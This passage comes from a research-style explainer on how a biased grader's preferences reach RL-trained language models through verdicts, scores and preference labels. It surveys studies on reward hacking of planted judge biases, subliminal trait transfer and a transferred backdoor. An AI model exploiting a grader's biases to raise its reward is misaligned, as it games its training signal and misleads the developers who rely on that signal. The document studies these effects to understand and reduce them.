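Suppose all four rollouts for the multiples-of-3 problem reach 1,683 by sound reasoning. Two of them set out their three steps as a list, which the judge slightly prefers. Here is what each kind of reward would do (the numbers are invented):

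| Reward | Answers with a list | Answers without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verdict | 1; advantage 0 | 1; advantage 0 |
| Judge's score, GRPO | 0.92; advantage +1 | 0.90; advantage −1 |
| Judge's score, mean subtracted only | 0.92; advantage +0.01 | 0.90; advantage −0.01 |
| Exact per-step marks | 1, 1, 1; advantage 0 | 1, 1, 1; advantage 0 |
| Judge's per-step scores, GRPO | 0.92 each; weights +3, +2, +1 | 0.90 each; weights −3, −2, −1 |
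| Preference labels | preferred in all four mixed pairs | never preferred in a mixed pair |

The exact verdict gives every answer in the group the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. With the judge's scores, GRPO gives advantages of ±1, the same as it would for two right and two wrong answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, the judge's scores would give advantages of ±0.01, compared with ±0.5 for two right and two wrong answers.

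Per-step rewards add no information about the grader's preferences if an exact program scores the steps. If the judge scores them, its small preference affects the reward at every step. *DeepSeekMath* sums the rewards from each step onward, which gives the first step three times the weight of the last.

The effect of preference labels depends on how consistent the labeller is. A judge that always picks the list produces the same labels as if lists were vastly better, and a reward model trained on them would give lists a large bonus. A noisy labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would pick the list only 50.5% of the time at a quality difference of 0.02. Each label would then carry about 0.00007 bits about which answer is better, so one bit would take about 14,000 labels.

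### Ten bits are enough for a disposition

Picking one disposition out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. Thinking Machines' training run on MATH produced 320,000 verdicts, so it would be enough for each verdict to carry an average of 0.00003 bits about the disposition. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run was about 17 times as long. Even the 208 bits in the 13-parameter adapter could, by a simple count, record about 20 such choices.

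Weak preferences can also get through a noisy channel. Suppose half of the rollouts show some habit, and a judge passes 51% of these and 50% of the others. After 250,000 rollouts, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is 0.2 percentage points, so the one-point difference is five standard errors. Among 1,000 habits that don't affect the verdict, the largest apparent effect would typically be just over three standard errors. The updates accumulate the correlation without any such test, in the same way as they do for a useful habit such as checking arithmetic.

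This calculation assumes that the policy shows the habit in some rollouts but not in others, and that the grader rewards it consistently. If a judge favours lists in half of its gradings and penalises them by the same amount in the rest, the effects cancel on average. If no rollout contains a list, the judge's preference has no effect.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) illustrates how much the policy's starting behaviour matters. The researchers built a judge that accepted every answer without a box, and a policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy not seeded with the behaviour left out the box only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts has about a 0.05% chance of containing such an answer.

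In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a continuous score by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on this reward with GRPO. They tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout) on both instruction-following tasks and medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

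They suggest that the other two features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time. Among the six that spread, those that occurred more often in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. A bonus could also lower the policy's benchmark score considerably. With a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

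Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast a feature spread once the policy had found it. The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard the layout is for the policy to produce. GRPO's division may also contribute, since it cancels the size of a bonus when the bonus accounts for most of the reward differences within a group.

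### How twelve verdicts removed a category

The most detailed evidence on pass-or-fail verdicts comes from the 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). The runs used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The grader could therefore influence the models only through its verdicts.

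Several of the graders were language models that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers used a threshold to turn this probability into a verdict, and they tried strict thresholds because the policy never learned to abstain with a lenient judge. With the strictest threshold on a Qwen judge, Llama stopped answering 98% of the questions about former states whose capitals it had known, such as the Roman Empire (Rome), although none of these questions were in the training set. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

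The judge recognized the answers. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for the Roman Republic, but the answer failed because the threshold was about 0.98. A coarse reward removes the effect of a small doubt only if the threshold is far from the judge's probability. Otherwise, it turns a gap of 0.02 into the full difference between a pass and a fail.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on 12 of the 750 training questions, all about former-state capitals and all answered correctly by Llama. The grader was otherwise about as lenient as an answer key. Llama refused to answer 5% of the unseen former-state capital questions it could answer correctly when the grader had accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it had rejected them. The twelve questions would account for only about 490 of the run's 30,720 rollouts. One bit is enough to identify which of the two graders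 Llama had trained with.

Llama also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judges did. A judge based on OLMo rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right and 46% of the present-day ones, but the policy it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Llama could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" after training with the Qwen judge, Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give.

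Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Correct knowledge didn't carry over well either, as graders that knew the answers corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. Counting bits doesn't show this difference, because a verdict can carry one bit about either a single answer or a whole category.

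A program that checks answers can cause the same kind of loss if it makes errors. On one of the three question sets, the program rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording didn't match the answer key. Llama then learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

These experiments cover short factual questions and small policies trained with LoRA, with two to six runs per setting. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how often this happens in open-ended work.

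### Scores for meaningless strings

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. In the best-known example, described in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a model instructed to love owls wrote strings of numbers, and a second copy of the model came to prefer owls after training on the numbers. Rewards carry much less information than training text.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that continuous scores can also pass on a trait. The policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the same base model as the policy, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge gave it. The policy was trained using GRPO with groups of eight for 80 steps and never saw any text from the judge.

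A policy's animal preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. The researchers therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite. They tested 48 combinations of policy, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few lists were valid. Transfer was clear in 17 combinations at a 5% false-discovery rate, including six in which the policy wrote only numbers.

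The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between paired runs. Effects on which animals the policies named in sampled answers were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A further experiment rewarded both judges' policies with the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one combination and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another, on a scale where 0.035 corresponds to the 7% change. This difference was only a few percent of the reward's variance, but it carried the trait. With invented words, much of the difference came from spelling, because the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name.

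Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in the same two combinations. Ranks are a fairly mild restriction, since the order of eight responses can still carry up to $\log_2(8!)=15.3$ bits. Pass-or-fail verdicts that passed only the top four would carry at most 6.1 bits per group. That would still allow about 15,700 bits over the whole run, far more than the 10 needed to single out a disposition. Kim and Choi did not report such a test.

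Other judges were instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, the policy had clearly shifted in six of twelve combinations, toward the judge's trait in four and away from it in two. The choice rates implied by the policies' answer probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point. These results show that undesirable traits can pass through scores, but not that the effect is often strong.

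Transfer depends heavily on the match between judge and policy. Kim and Choi found no clear transfer from judges in the other model family or from larger judges with 8 billion parameters. These judges' scores still contained the trait, but it appeared on different strings, which did not push the policy in the same direction. Anthropic reports a similar limit for generated text. Data from a model based on GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City between model families.

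Subliminal learning from text can be fragile even between matching models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the adapter's rank and the system prompt, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack an agentic environment transferred, but that the effect is sensitive to the precise setup.

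### Labels from a biased judge

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested preference labels in a similar way. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B model wrote five continuations of a number sequence. A second copy, told to love cats, lions or pandas, scored each continuation by how much that instruction raised its probability. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations became a labelled pair, and the neutral model was then trained with DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs.

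The study describes this as one bit per sample, but the judge also chose which two of the five continuations to compare. It could pick a best and a worst in 20 ways, so each choice could carry up to 4.3 bits. In another test, the judge saw only two continuations and had to name the one it preferred, which limits the label to one bit. The table gives the share of questions on which the trained model favoured the target animal more than a model trained on reversed labels did, so 50% would mean no transfer.

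| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five, by probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Preferred one of two, judge with instructions | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Preferred one of two, judge with instructions and fine-tuning | 2% | 84% | 62% |

Labels clearly passed on a preference for lions and cats when the judge chose from five continuations. Results with the more ordinary kind of label were much less reliable and often went in the wrong direction. The drop can't be attributed to the number of bits alone, because the method of judging also changed. The first method was unusually favourable to transfer because subtracting the neutral judge's score removed most other reasons for choosing one continuation over another. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because the 50 test questions were all variations of one question.

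Christian and colleagues trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on varying amounts of preference data to see how long they keep the values they inherit from pretraining. The two groups differed in how highly they ranked words about individual goals and relationships. With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed early on, then stabilised about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took around 100,000 pairs or more. Qwen-based reward models still differed from both groups after 100,000 pairs. A public pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed from each other after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original model.

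These experiments tested only the reward models, so they don't show how much of the inherited values would reach a policy.

### What a coarser reward filters out

None of these experiments compares verdicts, scores and labels from the same biased grader. They also use different traits, policies and measures, so ranking the channels by effect size would be a mistake. The closest comparison is the hallucination experiment by Chen and colleagues. When the reward was a 0–10 rating, the policy exploited the checker's preferences about style, and a pass-or-fail verdict from the same checker worked better. The experiment included no preference labels and no deliberately planted bias whose transfer could be measured.

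*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced an exact check of maths answers with a small judge's score from 1 to 5. The score rose sharply, while accuracy on the test set peaked early. The switch changed both the grader and the number of reward levels, so the extra levels may not have caused the problem. A KL penalty or the paper's own method prevented most of it.

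A better test would take one biased judge's scores for a set of rollouts and convert them to pass-or-fail verdicts at several thresholds, to ranks and to preference labels. Training a policy on each version would show how much of the judge's bias that version passes on and how much useful guidance it loses.

Filtering out a grader's own preferences unavoidably removes some useful guidance, because both arrive in the same reward. In the original version of the running example, rollouts A and B both got the right answer, but B used a false justification. An exact verdict on the answer leaves out both the judge's taste for lists and B's mistake. If a developer instead uses scores and ignores differences below 0.1, A keeps its lead of 0.2 over B, while the 0.02 advantage for using a list is removed. This works only when the judge's tastes affect scores less than the quality differences that matter.

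Using several judges filters out only the preferences they don't share. Yue and Vance found that a strict majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the capitals of former states that one policy had known and 95% of those the other had known, because most of the judges had the same doubts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that dropping rollouts on which judges disagree could also discard cases where only one judge correctly notices a safety problem.

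A grader's taste can even be useful. The OLMo judge led Llama to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong came out right. To measure what training loses without an outside grader, Yue and Vance also rewarded each policy for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agreed on. On a 100-point scale, these policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained on the answer key, and they refused to give only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. But policies trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes, and policies trained with a judge that could see the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher. Policies trained with either judge also kept giving the capitals, so a more accurate grader avoided the blind spot and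 still provided useful guidance.
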